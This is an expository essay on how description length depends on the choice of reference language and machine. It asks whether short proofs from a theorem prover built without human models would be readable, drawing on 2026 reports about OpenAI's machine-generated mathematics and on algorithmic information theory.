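# Reference languages and hidden reader models in measures of description length

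## Why readable machine output is sought through short descriptions

The description length of an object, such as a number, a table of measurements or a mathematical proof, is the number of bits or symbols in its shortest description in a fixed language. Statisticians use this measure to choose between competing explanations of data, because finding a regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. The measure also has a proposed use in AI safety, where a machine that has learned nothing about people might still produce output they can read, provided it keeps that output short.

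### Systems that hold no model of people

Most of today's prominent AI systems learn from text that people have written and ratings that people give. The alternative is a system restricted to one domain whose rules don't refer to people. Theorem proving, the usual example, doesn't involve anyone's preferences, at least not openly. The system needs a list of axioms, rules of inference, and a statement to prove. It searches for a chain of steps, each permitted by the rules, that leads from the axioms to the statement. A second program, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects the chain.

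In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for more work on safe AI that operates without human models, alongside approaches that rely on them. A human model is, roughly, a part of an AI system that represents human preferences, judgement, thought or behaviour. One of their reasons is that inspecting a system's output gives a person better evidence if the system has not already been fitted to human judgement. They did not present their case as decisive.

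Theorem proving is one of their examples of a complex task that can be specified without reference to humans, though they also conceded that it is not obvious how to put such a system to good use. Readability is part of the difficulty, because a proof checker tests only whether each step follows from the rules, whether the proof has twenty lines or two million. A search that aims only to pass the checker therefore does not favour proofs that a mathematician could follow.

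### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians ran into this difficulty after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI released a write-up of the proof and a formalisation in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the result because the code compiled, but they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans" and complained that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine.

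On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). In the accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was sharing Lean formalisations of many of the proofs and promised to improve the exposition in future releases. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

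It is harder to establish how readable the 722 manuscripts are. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that at least some of them are incomprehensible even to experts. A senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems told her he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the citation of other authors was better in the papers he had looked at. These impressions cover a few of several hundred papers, and they do not show that the papers with Lean proofs are the ones readers cannot follow.

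The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence, although its Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose finding is reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks that the code reflects a genuine solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the formal check covers only the proof in the code, not the prose proof that a mathematician would read. Experts now spend time checking for such mismatches. OpenAI's later manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* says that the expert assessments of its central material mainly checked that the Lean formalisation agrees with the claims in ordinary language.

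Ken Ono, founding mathematician of the start-up Axiom, said in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that the company aims to pair human-readable proofs with machine-checkable Lean versions.

The episode shows only that a proof can pass a checker even if readers learn very little from it. It does not test AI without human models, because OpenAI's systems are language models trained on enormous quantities of human writing, which Kumar and Garrabrant regard as a likely way for a system to acquire a human model. A system that had never seen a human-written proof would presumably start from a worse position.

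### Brevity as a stand-in for readability

Length is the natural candidate for a measure of readability, because a program can compute it from the output alone and short proofs tend to be easier to read. Among the proofs that the checker accepts, the system keeps the shortest it can find, without needing human ratings. Training the system on mathematicians' judgments of which proofs are clear would teach it what looks clear to people, which the restricted system was meant to do without. Kumar and Garrabrant do not propose using length, though it is one way to answer their call.

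A short text gives the reader less to get through, and it can also be easier to understand, because shortening a sequence requires finding a pattern in it, and the short version shows that pattern. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program that loops over the block prints all of it, and anyone who reads the program knows what the sequence is. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself will print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random, and a good code shortens it to about 7,200 bits. The hope is that short proofs would also show their patterns, so that a system pushed to write them would state a recurring argument once and refer back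 to it.

There are reasons to doubt that shorter output is easier to read. Gómez-Serrano felt the Navier–Stokes paper lacked guidance on which of its parts matter. Such guidance adds length without proving anything, so a strict length criterion would remove it. More fundamentally, a compressed file of a novel is much shorter than the novel, but nobody can read it because it is written in a code for the decompression program. Brevity can help a human reader only if the system measures length in a language the reader can use.

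### Length exists only relative to a language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The number one thousand takes 1,000 strokes in tally marks, four digits in decimal notation (1000) and one letter in Roman numerals (M). The language used to measure length is called the reference language. Its primitives are the symbols or operations it provides without defining them. Tally notation has one primitive, the stroke, while decimal notation has ten digits.

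Changing the language can also reverse which of two descriptions is shorter. In decimal notation, 999 is shorter than 1000, but in Roman numerals, CMXCIX is longer than M. A rule that picks the shorter numeral therefore picks 999 in decimal notation and 1000 in Roman numerals, and a rule that picks the shorter of two proofs can be reversed in the same way. For a system that selects its output by length, this reversal matters more than the change in the lengths themselves.

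Languages for mathematics and programming have further parts:

- A library is a stock of named definitions and lemmas (auxiliary results with proofs of their own) that a description may use by name. With "prime" in the library, a proof can use that one word where it would otherwise need "a whole number greater than one that only one and itself divide".
- An interpreter is a program that lets one language or machine read descriptions written for another, such as a program that takes the four digits of 1000 and prints a thousand strokes.
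- The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine, one able to run any program, output that string. For the 10,000 bits of repeated 0001 it is very low, because the one-line loop is enough.
- A two-part code is a description whose cost is the length of a model or library plus the length of the item given that model or library. A table of the times that objects take to fall from various heights can be replaced by the formula for falling bodies, the heights, and the small errors that the formula leaves.

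Kolmogorov complexity still depends on a choice of notation, because someone has to choose the universal machine, even though such a machine can run any program. As Grünwald explains, for any data, the shortest programs in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that guarantee is of little use when there is little data. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so a working system has to use a narrower language or settle for the shortest description it has found so far.

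If the length of the library isn't counted, a system could also cheat by storing an entire proof there under a one-letter name and then presenting a proof one letter long. A two-part code prevents this by counting the length of both the library and the proof. In Grünwald's notation, the system minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis or model, D is the data, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the length of the data for someone who already has H. If one fits a curve to a set of points, a more elaborate curve takes more bits to write down but leaves smaller errors to record, so the total is usually lowest for a curve of moderate complexity. For proofs, H is the library and D is the proof. The library must still be written in some language, though, and Grünwald points out that L(H) for the same hypothesis can be very large under one code and quite small under another.

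The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, but this does not imply that a criterion of length must contain a model of people. The dependence is a fact about counting, and it holds even for a language whose symbols were drawn at random or for two machines exchanging messages with no person involved. Saying that a particular language represents a reader is a much stronger claim about its content. It means that the language's primitives and the names in its library carry information about what some reader already knows or finds easy to grasp, and a randomly drawn language gives no support for that.

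It is harder to say how far actual languages depend on human judgement. Decimal notation probably has ten digits because people have ten fingers, which is a fact about people but hardly one about their judgement. A library of mathematical definitions does reflect judgement, because mathematicians decided which concepts deserved a name and presumably chose the ones they found useful to think with. Kumar and Garrabrant noticed something similar in the tasks that people set for machines, where even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. A system that uses such a library to shorten its proofs has access to the mathematicians' choices, even if it has never seen a rating or a record of human behaviour. Since people made the language for one another, it is unclear whether the length of a text in it is still a criterion independent of them.

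## How far the choice of language can change a description length

Any two universal machines agree on the Kolmogorov complexity of every string to within a fixed number of bits. This result, the invariance theorem, comes from independent work by Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin in the 1960s. It is the usual answer to the complaint that complexity depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Whether the theorem helps a system that selects proofs by length depends on how large the fixed number is and how long the proofs are.

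### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and let K_U(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x on U. According to the theorem there is a number c, which depends on the two machines but not on x, such that for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof needs only Solomonoff's definition of universality. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) compares this definition with Kolmogorov's, which is slightly weaker. A machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does exactly what V does with p alone. The string v is an interpreter, which Solomonoff called the "translation instructions" between the machines. Suppose p is the shortest program for x on V, with length K_V(x). Given v followed by p, U outputs x. This combined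 program has length |v| + K_V(x), where |v| is the length of v in bits. The shortest program for x on U can be no longer than that, so the inequality holds with c = |v|. The same interpreter works for every x, so c does not depend on x.

Exchanging U and V gives the reverse inequality, with a different interpreter that may have a very different length. The invariance constant is the largest possible difference between a string's description lengths on the two machines, and it is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

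*Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a tiny programming language that Tromp designed to keep such constants small. In the language's byte-based version, he wrote an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight one-character commands. If a 5,000-bit Brainfuck program prints some string, then that string has a 5,837-bit description in Tromp's language: the interpreter, the program, and one eight-bit character to mark the program's end. A bound in the other direction would require an interpreter for Tromp's language written in Brainfuck, which he leaves as an exercise.

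Even a one-bit difference can affect a statement about complexity. Bauwens and colleagues note that some universal machines assign every string an even complexity and others assign every string an odd one. Whether a complexity is even or odd is therefore a property of the machine, not of the string.

### A machine built around one string

The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, shows how bad things can get with an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a string s that records a million tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than s makes U_nice output it. Müller then defines a second machine, U_bad, by two rules:

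- Given the program 0, U_bad outputs s.
- Given a program that begins with 1, U_bad drops the 1 and does whatever U_nice does with the rest.

U_bad is still universal, because it can do everything U_nice can with one extra bit. Yet the complexity of s is about 1,000,000 on U_nice and 1 on U_bad.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the inequality still holds in both directions. The interpreter for U_nice on U_bad is the single bit 1, so replacing U_nice with U_bad lengthens no string's shortest description by more than one bit. The interpreter for U_bad on U_nice has to contain s, so the constant in that direction is about a million bits, as large as s itself.

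Müller accepts that U_bad seems unnatural, but the theory treats all universal machines as equals. He tried to rank them by how hard they are to emulate, then proved that this approach fails.

The string s could also be a formal proof written out in bits. A two-part code would not prevent this, because it counts the length of the library and the proof but not of the machine that reads them, and U_bad stores the text in the machine. One could also count the length of the machine's description, but that description needs a further language, which must also be chosen. U_bad would not arise by accident, but milder versions of it are common. A language with a built-in operation for integration shortens proofs about integrals for the same reason that U_bad shortens the description of s.

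The effect of the language depends on whether one chooses the machines or the sequence first. If one fixes two machines and then looks at longer and longer stretches of a sequence, the two complexities divided by the length of the stretch converge. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything" when the machines are chosen after the sequence. This second case applies to a system that compares two given proofs, unless its designers had a reason to settle on a machine beforehand.

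### When a ranking survives a change of machine

A reversal does not require a machine as contrived as U_bad. Suppose that two machines V and U never disagree by more than c = 5 bits about any string, and that two strings x and y have the following complexities (the numbers are invented):

| String | Complexity on V | Complexity on U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| y | 9 | 8 | 1 |

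Both differences are within the 5-bit limit, so the example is consistent with the theorem. The simpler string is y on V and x on U.

A larger gap would have ruled this out. Suppose that V ranks x as simpler than y by a gap of g bits, so that K_V(y) − K_V(x) = g. In the worst case for this ranking, the move to U makes x longer by c bits and y shorter by c bits:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c and K_U(y) ≥ K_V(y) − c.

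Subtracting the first from the second gives K_U(y) − K_U(x) ≥ g − 2c. The right-hand side is positive only when the gap g exceeds 2c, so the theorem guarantees a ranking only then. With c = 5, strings of complexity 10 and 21 must keep their order, but strings of complexity 10 and 19 might not, since they could move to 15 and 14. If one knows the lengths of both interpreters, their sum can replace 2c, which helps when one is much shorter than the other.

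Within the limit, a change of language can put description lengths in any order. Delahaye and Zenil (2008) point out in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that for any two strings, one can construct a universal machine that reverses which has the shorter description. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a more general version for hypotheses that receive a higher probability the shorter their description is. The relative probabilities of any finite set of these hypotheses depend entirely on the language, because a language may pair any finite set of descriptions with any finite set of hypotheses.

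The 2c rule is a worst-case bound, so actual rankings may be more stable than it suggests. Two proofs of the same theorem often use the same definitions and style of argument, in which case a change of language would lengthen or shorten both by similar amounts and leave their order unchanged. This is less likely when the proofs use different methods. For example, if one is geometric and the other algebraic, a language with built-in geometric operations shortens the first much more than the second. Readers would also most like to know which proof is easier to follow when the methods differ.

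### Estimates of the constant

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose the reference machine non-arbitrarily. Bauwens and colleagues quote his guess that complexities measured with different "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. Complexity appears as an exponent in many formulas, where an error of 10 bits changes the result by a factor of 1,024. For such uses, Kolmogorov's student Levin thought a constant acceptable only if it was in the tens of bits. He constructed a specific measure and expected one version to stay within several tens of bits of other natural measures. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used his measure since.

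Tromp's work shows how small a universal program can be. Bauwens and colleagues give 425 bits for his universal combinator, a program that can run any other program in the same notation, and Tromp's own page lists a universal machine of only 232 bits. Both figures are for a language interpreting itself, but the invariance constant depends on interpreting a different language. The 829 bits for interpreting Brainfuck are more relevant, though Brainfuck is about as simple as a usable language can be.

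The constants are much larger for the languages programmers use. Bauwens and colleagues recall that on old 8-bit computers, an interpreter or compiler for a language such as Pascal could sometimes fit into a few kilobytes. From this they infer constants of 10^4 to 10^5 bits, though they call the comparison only a rough analogy. Kolmogorov had hoped the constant would stay below about 10^4 bits.

Simple arithmetic, which does not come from any of these authors, shows how much this matters for proofs. A formal proof of twenty lines, at 60 characters per line and eight bits per character, has 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits. The table converts the estimates of c into the gap that a ranking needs to be safe from a change of language.

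| Estimate | Value taken for c | Safe gap (2c) | The gap as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's target | 50 bits | 100 bits | about 12 characters |
| Kolmogorov's guess | 300 bits | 600 bits | 75 characters, just over one line |
| Practical languages, low end | 10,000 bits | 20,000 bits | 2,500 characters, about 42 lines |
| Practical languages, high end | 100,000 bits | 200,000 bits | 25,000 characters, about 417 lines |

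If Levin or Kolmogorov was right about the size of the constant, changing the language cannot reverse the ranking of two twenty-line proofs when one is a couple of lines shorter than the other. With practical languages, no ranking of such proofs is guaranteed to hold, because the required gap is more than twice the length of a whole proof. The gap matters less for long proofs. At 3,000 characters a page, OpenAI's 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem has about four million bits, and even the largest gap in the table amounts to only eight of its pages. These figures treat a proof as plain text. Its shortest description is presumably much shorter, so the constant is larger relative to that description than the figures suggest.

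The theorem limits the disagreement between languages only for universal machines. A practical system that used the length criterion would probably count symbols in a narrower notation, and the disagreement between two such notations can grow without limit. For example, a 1 followed by n zeros takes n + 1 digits in decimal notation but 10^n strokes in tally marks, and no constant covers the difference for every n.

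### Long texts and large collections

Defenders of the theory, such as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, answer that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, because predictions become independent of the machine as the sequence grows. Müller agrees that a fixed constant matters little for long enough strings, but he adds that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short ones. A single lemma is also short enough for the constant to matter.

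Rathmanner and Hutter also propose handling short sequences by putting prior knowledge in front of them. In the extreme case, the added text would be all of scientific knowledge, making even a brief sequence the end of a very long one. For a proof, the natural addition would be the mathematical literature. The proof's length would then depend less on the machine and more on what mathematicians have already written. This may well be better for a human reader, but the design was meant to avoid giving the system a large body of human writing.

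A more promising way to get long data is to score a system on a whole collection of proofs. Suppose the system picks collection A, which has the lowest complexity on U, while collection B has the lowest complexity on V. A's complexity is at most c bits higher on V than on U. On U, A's complexity is no higher than B's, and B's is at most c bits higher on U than on V. A's complexity on V is therefore within 2c bits of the lowest possible. A gap of 200,000 bits spread over 100,000 proofs is two bits per proof, which looks negligible.

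Unfortunately, a difference of a few bits per proof is enough to allow a collection that nobody can read. Suppose someone replaces every letter in a readable collection with the next one in the alphabet. Short programs can make and undo this change, so on any universal machine the complexities of the two collections differ by at most a small constant. The same is true of every fixed cipher with a short program. As the text gets longer, the choice of machine matters less, but so does the difference between the plain and enciphered texts. Kolmogorov complexity is stable for long texts because notation barely affects it, even though notation strongly affects whether people can read them.

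### Predictions that converge

Another defence, from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, is that data eventually correct for the choice of machine. In this theory, the description length of a hypothesis sets its prior probability, the probability it has before any data arrive. Each extra bit halves that probability. Two machines give different priors, but if a computable process generates the data, both lead to the right predictions in the long run with probability one.

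Sterkenburg gives a bound that implies a limit on how much a poor choice of language can worsen prediction. He measures a predictor's loss at each step as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome, so a predictor that gives each bit a probability of one half loses one bit per step. Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted mixture of many others, and its total loss exceeds that of any member by at most −log w, where w is the member's initial weight. The mixture built on U contains the one built on V with a weight of about 2^−c. Using U instead of V therefore adds at most about c bits to the total loss, however long the sequence is.

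This is a strong guarantee for a predictor that runs forever, but if c is 100,000 bits, the extra loss can be as large as the loss from guessing 100,000 coin tosses. Muhlstein accepts that learning eventually succeeds from any starting language, but he proves that for any finite amount of data, some choice of language can change a ranking. Sterkenburg adds that any two of Solomonoff's predictors disagree forever on some sequences, even though the long-run guarantee holds with probability one.

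The more serious difficulty is that, unlike in a prediction problem, the system chooses the more readable of two proofs only once, and no later observation reveals that it measured length in a poor language. Readers could reveal this by reporting which proof they found easier, but the system was meant to do without such human judgements.

### Agreement among small machines

U_bad shows what can happen in the worst case. Delahaye and Zenil tested how much ordinary machines disagree in practice on very short strings, using two simple models of computation. The first was the set of all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The second was the set of 256 elementary cellular automata, which update each cell in a row according to its own value and those of its two neighbours.

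Each Turing machine ran once on a tape of 0s and once on a tape of 1s. Each automaton started once from a single 1 among 0s and once from a single 0 among 1s. For strings of length n, the runs were stopped after 10n steps and the appearances of each string were counted. Each string's frequency was used to estimate its complexity, since strings with short programs should appear more often when many programs are run. Among the Turing machines' outputs of length three, 000 and 111 together made up about 87%.

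Delahaye and Zenil then grouped each string with its mirror image and with the versions that have 0s and 1s swapped, assuming that all of these are equally complex. Finally, they compared the two models using the Spearman and Pearson coefficients. The Spearman coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, while the Pearson coefficient compares the frequencies themselves.

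| String length | Groups ranked | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The agreement suggests that the same strings tend to be simple on machines that were not built around a particular string. Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that the two rankings approach a common limit as the strings grow longer, and they propose calling a machine natural if it preserves that order.

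The comparison covers only 11 of the 1,056 groups of strings of length twelve (a count that follows from the symmetries), presumably because such small machines produced few of the others. The high coefficients therefore describe the most common and most regular strings. Delahaye and Zenil expect random-looking strings to keep changing places at the bottom of the ranking. Even a coefficient of 0.8 leaves some pairs in the opposite order, and a system that chooses between two proofs depends on the order of a single pair. The experiment also provides little evidence about languages that differ in their built-in concepts, since both models work only with cells that hold a 0 or a 1.

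### What happens when the measure has to run on a computer

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, like the shortest descriptions it is based on. The usual reply to this objection is that the prior has computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2023) argues that anyone who gives this reply can no longer answer the objection about the choice of machine by appealing to converging predictions. The convergence results hold for the ideal prior, but its computable approximations do not always converge.

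For any computable predictor, a construction that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and that Sterkenburg presents in a short form, produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Each step computes the probabilities that the predictor gives to 0 and to 1, and makes the next bit one to which it gave at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Every computable approximation therefore fails on some computable sequence, and there is no general reason to expect two approximations that fail on different sequences to end up agreeing.

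A theorem prover that measures its output with a compression program, or that keeps the shortest proof it finds within a time limit, uses a computable approximation. Its designers cannot assume that a different starting language would have led to the same proofs, even after a very long run, so they need another reason for their choice of language. Levin foresaw this difficulty, writing that to reduce the arbitrariness to a few bits, "we must have a very explicit idea of the concept of 'naturalness'".

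## Attempts to find a language that favours no reader

Several authors have tried to supply the explicit idea of naturalness that Levin asked for. If one of them had succeeded, a theorem prover could measure the length of its proofs in a language chosen without a particular reader in mind. Most of the attempts come from the theory of computation, but philosophers had already met the problem when asking what makes one scientific theory simpler than another.

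### A short interpreter on an agreed machine

Universality alone does not make a machine natural, since U_bad, the machine with a million coin tosses built in, is universal. A stricter definition of universality doesn't help either. Bauwens and colleagues take any machine that meets Kolmogorov's weaker requirement and construct one that meets Solomonoff's stricter requirement and gives every string the same complexity as the original machine did. A program that starts with a long enough run of zeros is never the shortest program for any string, because stating the length of the run takes fewer bits than writing it out. The new machine can therefore treat those programs as input to a universal machine without changing any string's complexity.

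Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, regard assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor, as fairly unbiased, at least for processors with simple instructions. Someone could invent a programming language in which the command "print j" outputs a long, random-looking string, but a compiler would have to translate the program into assembly language before it could run, and the translation would have to contain the whole string. An engineer could still wire the string into the processor itself. Rathmanner and Hutter answer only that such a design would clearly not be natural.

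Rathmanner and Hutter also offer a formal test, in which a machine counts as natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine agreed on beforehand. If the reference machine is U_nice, U_bad fails because its interpreter is about a million bits long, but if the reference machine is U_bad, both pass. The result depends on the reference machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that there is no consensus on one and that looking for the most natural one would be circular.

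The word "short" is also vague until someone sets a limit in bits. A limit of 500 bits would admit up to 2^501 − 1 machines, one for each possible interpreter, and some of them could have a forty-character formula built in. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the exact choice matters little, because any two natural systems have short interpreters for each other. They call this an assumption, and it helps only someone who can already recognise a natural system.

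People could also agree on a machine by convention. Bauwens and colleagues note that "x is simpler than y" would then have an objective, though somewhat arbitrary, meaning, and that theorems could include actual constants. For example, one standard inequality about the complexity of a pair of strings holds for Tromp's machine with a constant of 1,876 bits. Chaitin defined complexity with a version of the programming language LISP, but apparently nobody else has made any real use of his machine. A convention would let two laboratories compare their measurements, but it would not make the language neutral.

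### The simplest machine

Another idea is to apply the criterion of brevity to the machines themselves and choose the simplest. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, points out that this starts a regress. Finding the simplest machine requires a measure of simplicity, and if that measure is program length, it requires a reference machine. Muhlstein gives a related argument that no language is privileged. A language can run its own descriptions directly but needs an interpreter for those of any other language, so whichever language one takes as the default appears simplest.

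Simplicity could still be measured against something other than a language. Goertzel considers physics, where the simplest program could be the one that a physical system can run with the least energy. He objects that if physicists find the laws of nature by choosing the simplest theory, the regress returns. He accepts that one can provisionally assume current physics and measure simplicity relative to it, which would probably satisfy an engineer.

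Energy has a different drawback as a measure of readability, because the amount needed to run a program depends on the device. The energy a computer chip uses is weak evidence of how much effort a mathematician needs to read a proof. The energy used by the mathematician's brain might be more informative, but that would be measuring a human reader.

Goertzel proposes using several measures of simplicity at once. One hypothesis is preferred to another only if it is at least as simple on every measure and simpler on at least one. A theorem prover could apply this rule to several languages, discarding a proof only when another is at least as short in every language and shorter in at least one. The designers would still have to choose the languages. Including the language of every universal machine would not work, because for any two strings some universal machine reverses the order of their complexities,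 so the prover would never discard a proof.

### A random walk among machines

Müller tried to rank machines by how hard they are to emulate. In his scheme, all universal machines emulate one another at random, so nobody has to choose a starting machine.

After reading the first bit of its program, a machine U goes on to act as a machine U_0 if the bit is 0, or U_1 if it is 1, where U_0(y) = U(0y) and U_1(y) = U(1y) for every remaining program y. When U is universal, at least one of U_0 and U_1 is universal too. Müller's random walk starts at any universal machine and, if both of these machines are universal, moves to one of them by using a coin toss as the next bit. If only one is universal, the walk moves to that one.

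From U_bad, the bit 1 leads to U_nice, while the bit 0 leads to a machine that can output only the stored string. The walk therefore always goes from U_bad to U_nice. It returns only if the coin produces a sequence containing the million stored tosses, which has a probability of roughly 2^−1,000,000. A long walk should therefore spend far more time at U_nice than at U_bad, which matches intuition.

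Müller hoped that the walk had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities μ(U) for the machines that stays the same after one more step. He could then have defined the probability of a string s as an average over all universal machines,

P(s) = Σ μ(U) P_U(s),

where P_U(s) is the probability that U outputs s when coin tosses supply its program. The negative logarithm of P(s) would have been a complexity that did not depend on any single machine.

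He proved that no such distribution exists by constructing an endless chain of universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. The machine M_i reads a block of i bits. If they are all 0, it acts from then on as some fixed universal machine, which guarantees that M_i is universal too. After any other block it acts as M_{i+1}. The walk therefore leaves the chain with probability 1/2 at M_1, 1/4 at M_2, 1/8 at M_3 and so on. The probability that it never leaves is

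(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M_1 thus has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning there. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, it can always reach this chain and follow it without returning. In the long run, the probability of finding the walk at any particular machine falls to zero, so the limiting probabilities cannot add up to one. Müller compares M_1 to a computer virus, because each machine in the chain mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

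One could exclude the chain by restricting the walk to a smaller collection of machines. Some collections, including suitable finite ones, have a stationary distribution μ, although Müller knew of no interesting example. In such a collection, if V has an interpreter of k bits on U, then μ(V) is at least 2^−k times μ(U), so a machine that is easy to emulate cannot be much less probable than the machine that emulates it. But the result then depends on which collection one chooses.

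### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof matters more for readability because it explains why a neutral choice is so hard to find. Let σ be a computable renaming, which is a permutation of the set of all strings that a program can carry out. For any machine C, there is a renamed machine, σ∘C, that runs C and applies σ to the output. If C turns into D after reading a certain bit, σ∘C turns into σ∘D after reading the same bit, so renaming every output leaves the pattern of emulation unchanged.

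The random walk depends only on that pattern. If a collection has a stationary distribution and contains the renamed version of each of its machines, then C and σ∘C must have the same probability, and so must the strings s and σ(s). The collection of all universal machines contains the renamed version of each machine under every computable renaming. Infinitely many strings would therefore have the same probability, which would have to be zero.

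No smaller collection is uniquely natural either. If one collection has a stationary distribution, applying σ to all its machines gives another that has the same pattern of emulation and that we have as much reason to call natural.

Müller goes on to argue that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail in this way. He considers a physicist who wants the complexity of the exact state of a box of gas. The physicist first has to write the state as a string, and could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. If a machine can produce both encodings and each gives every state its own string, a computable renaming σ turns the first into the second. The state m has complexity K(e(m)) under the first encoding, e, and K(σ(e(m))) under the second, and nothing about the gas determines which is correct.

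This general claim is an argument rather than a theorem, and it doesn't show that the ambiguity is large. A short program can swap positions and velocities, so this renaming changes the complexity by only a few bits. One could object that a formal proof, unlike a box of gas, is already a string. Müller's answer is that there are several ways to read an output from a machine's tape, so someone still has to choose one. For a Lean proof, Lean's designers made that choice.

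The symmetry also suggests that a perfectly neutral measure would be useless for finding readable proofs. Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes a plain text from the same text in a letter cipher. The cipher only renames letters, so a measure would have to favour some names over others to prefer the plain text, and one that treats all renamings alike could not distinguish the two at all.

### Counting gates

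Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A circuit complexity formulation of algorithmic information theory*, measure complexity with Boolean circuits instead of universal machines. These circuits are networks of simple gates that each turn one or two bits into a single bit. A string whose length is a power of two can serve as the table of outputs of such a circuit. For a sixteen-bit string, the circuit takes four input bits, which give a position from 0000 to 1111, and outputs the string's bit at that position. The string's complexity depends on how many gates the smallest such circuit needs. The string 0000000011111111 needs no gates, because its bit at each position equals the first input bit.

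This measure has advantages. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable partly because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, whereas a circuit always produces its output in time proportional to its number of gates. Wyeth and Sturtivant also point out that a single type of gate, NAND, is enough to build every circuit. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

The choice of gates still affects the ranking. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and a NAND gate outputs the opposite. If NAND is the only primitive, NAND takes one gate and AND takes two, so NAND is the simpler function. If the primitives are AND, OR and NOT, AND takes one gate and NAND takes two. For larger circuits, changing from AND, OR and NOT to NAND can triple the number of gates, and changing back can double it. A ranking is therefore certain to survive the change only if one circuit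 is more than six times as large as the other. For long objects, this guarantee is weaker than the one for universal machines, where description lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

The measure also depends on how one numbers the positions. Renumbering them can turn 0000000011111111 into any of the 12,870 strings with eight 0s and eight 1s, and all but four of these need at least one gate. To measure a proof, one must also choose which bits stand for each of its symbols.

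### Refined minimum description length

Statisticians have a more modest goal than finding a neutral universal machine. They want to compare a few models of the same data, and here they have removed a good deal of arbitrariness. Grünwald calls the version based on two-part codes crude, since its results depend on how one encodes the hypotheses. In the refined version, which Rissanen developed, no code for individual hypotheses is needed. A model here means a whole family of hypotheses, such as all coins with any bias, and the length of the data D under a model is

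L(D|Ĥ) + COMP,

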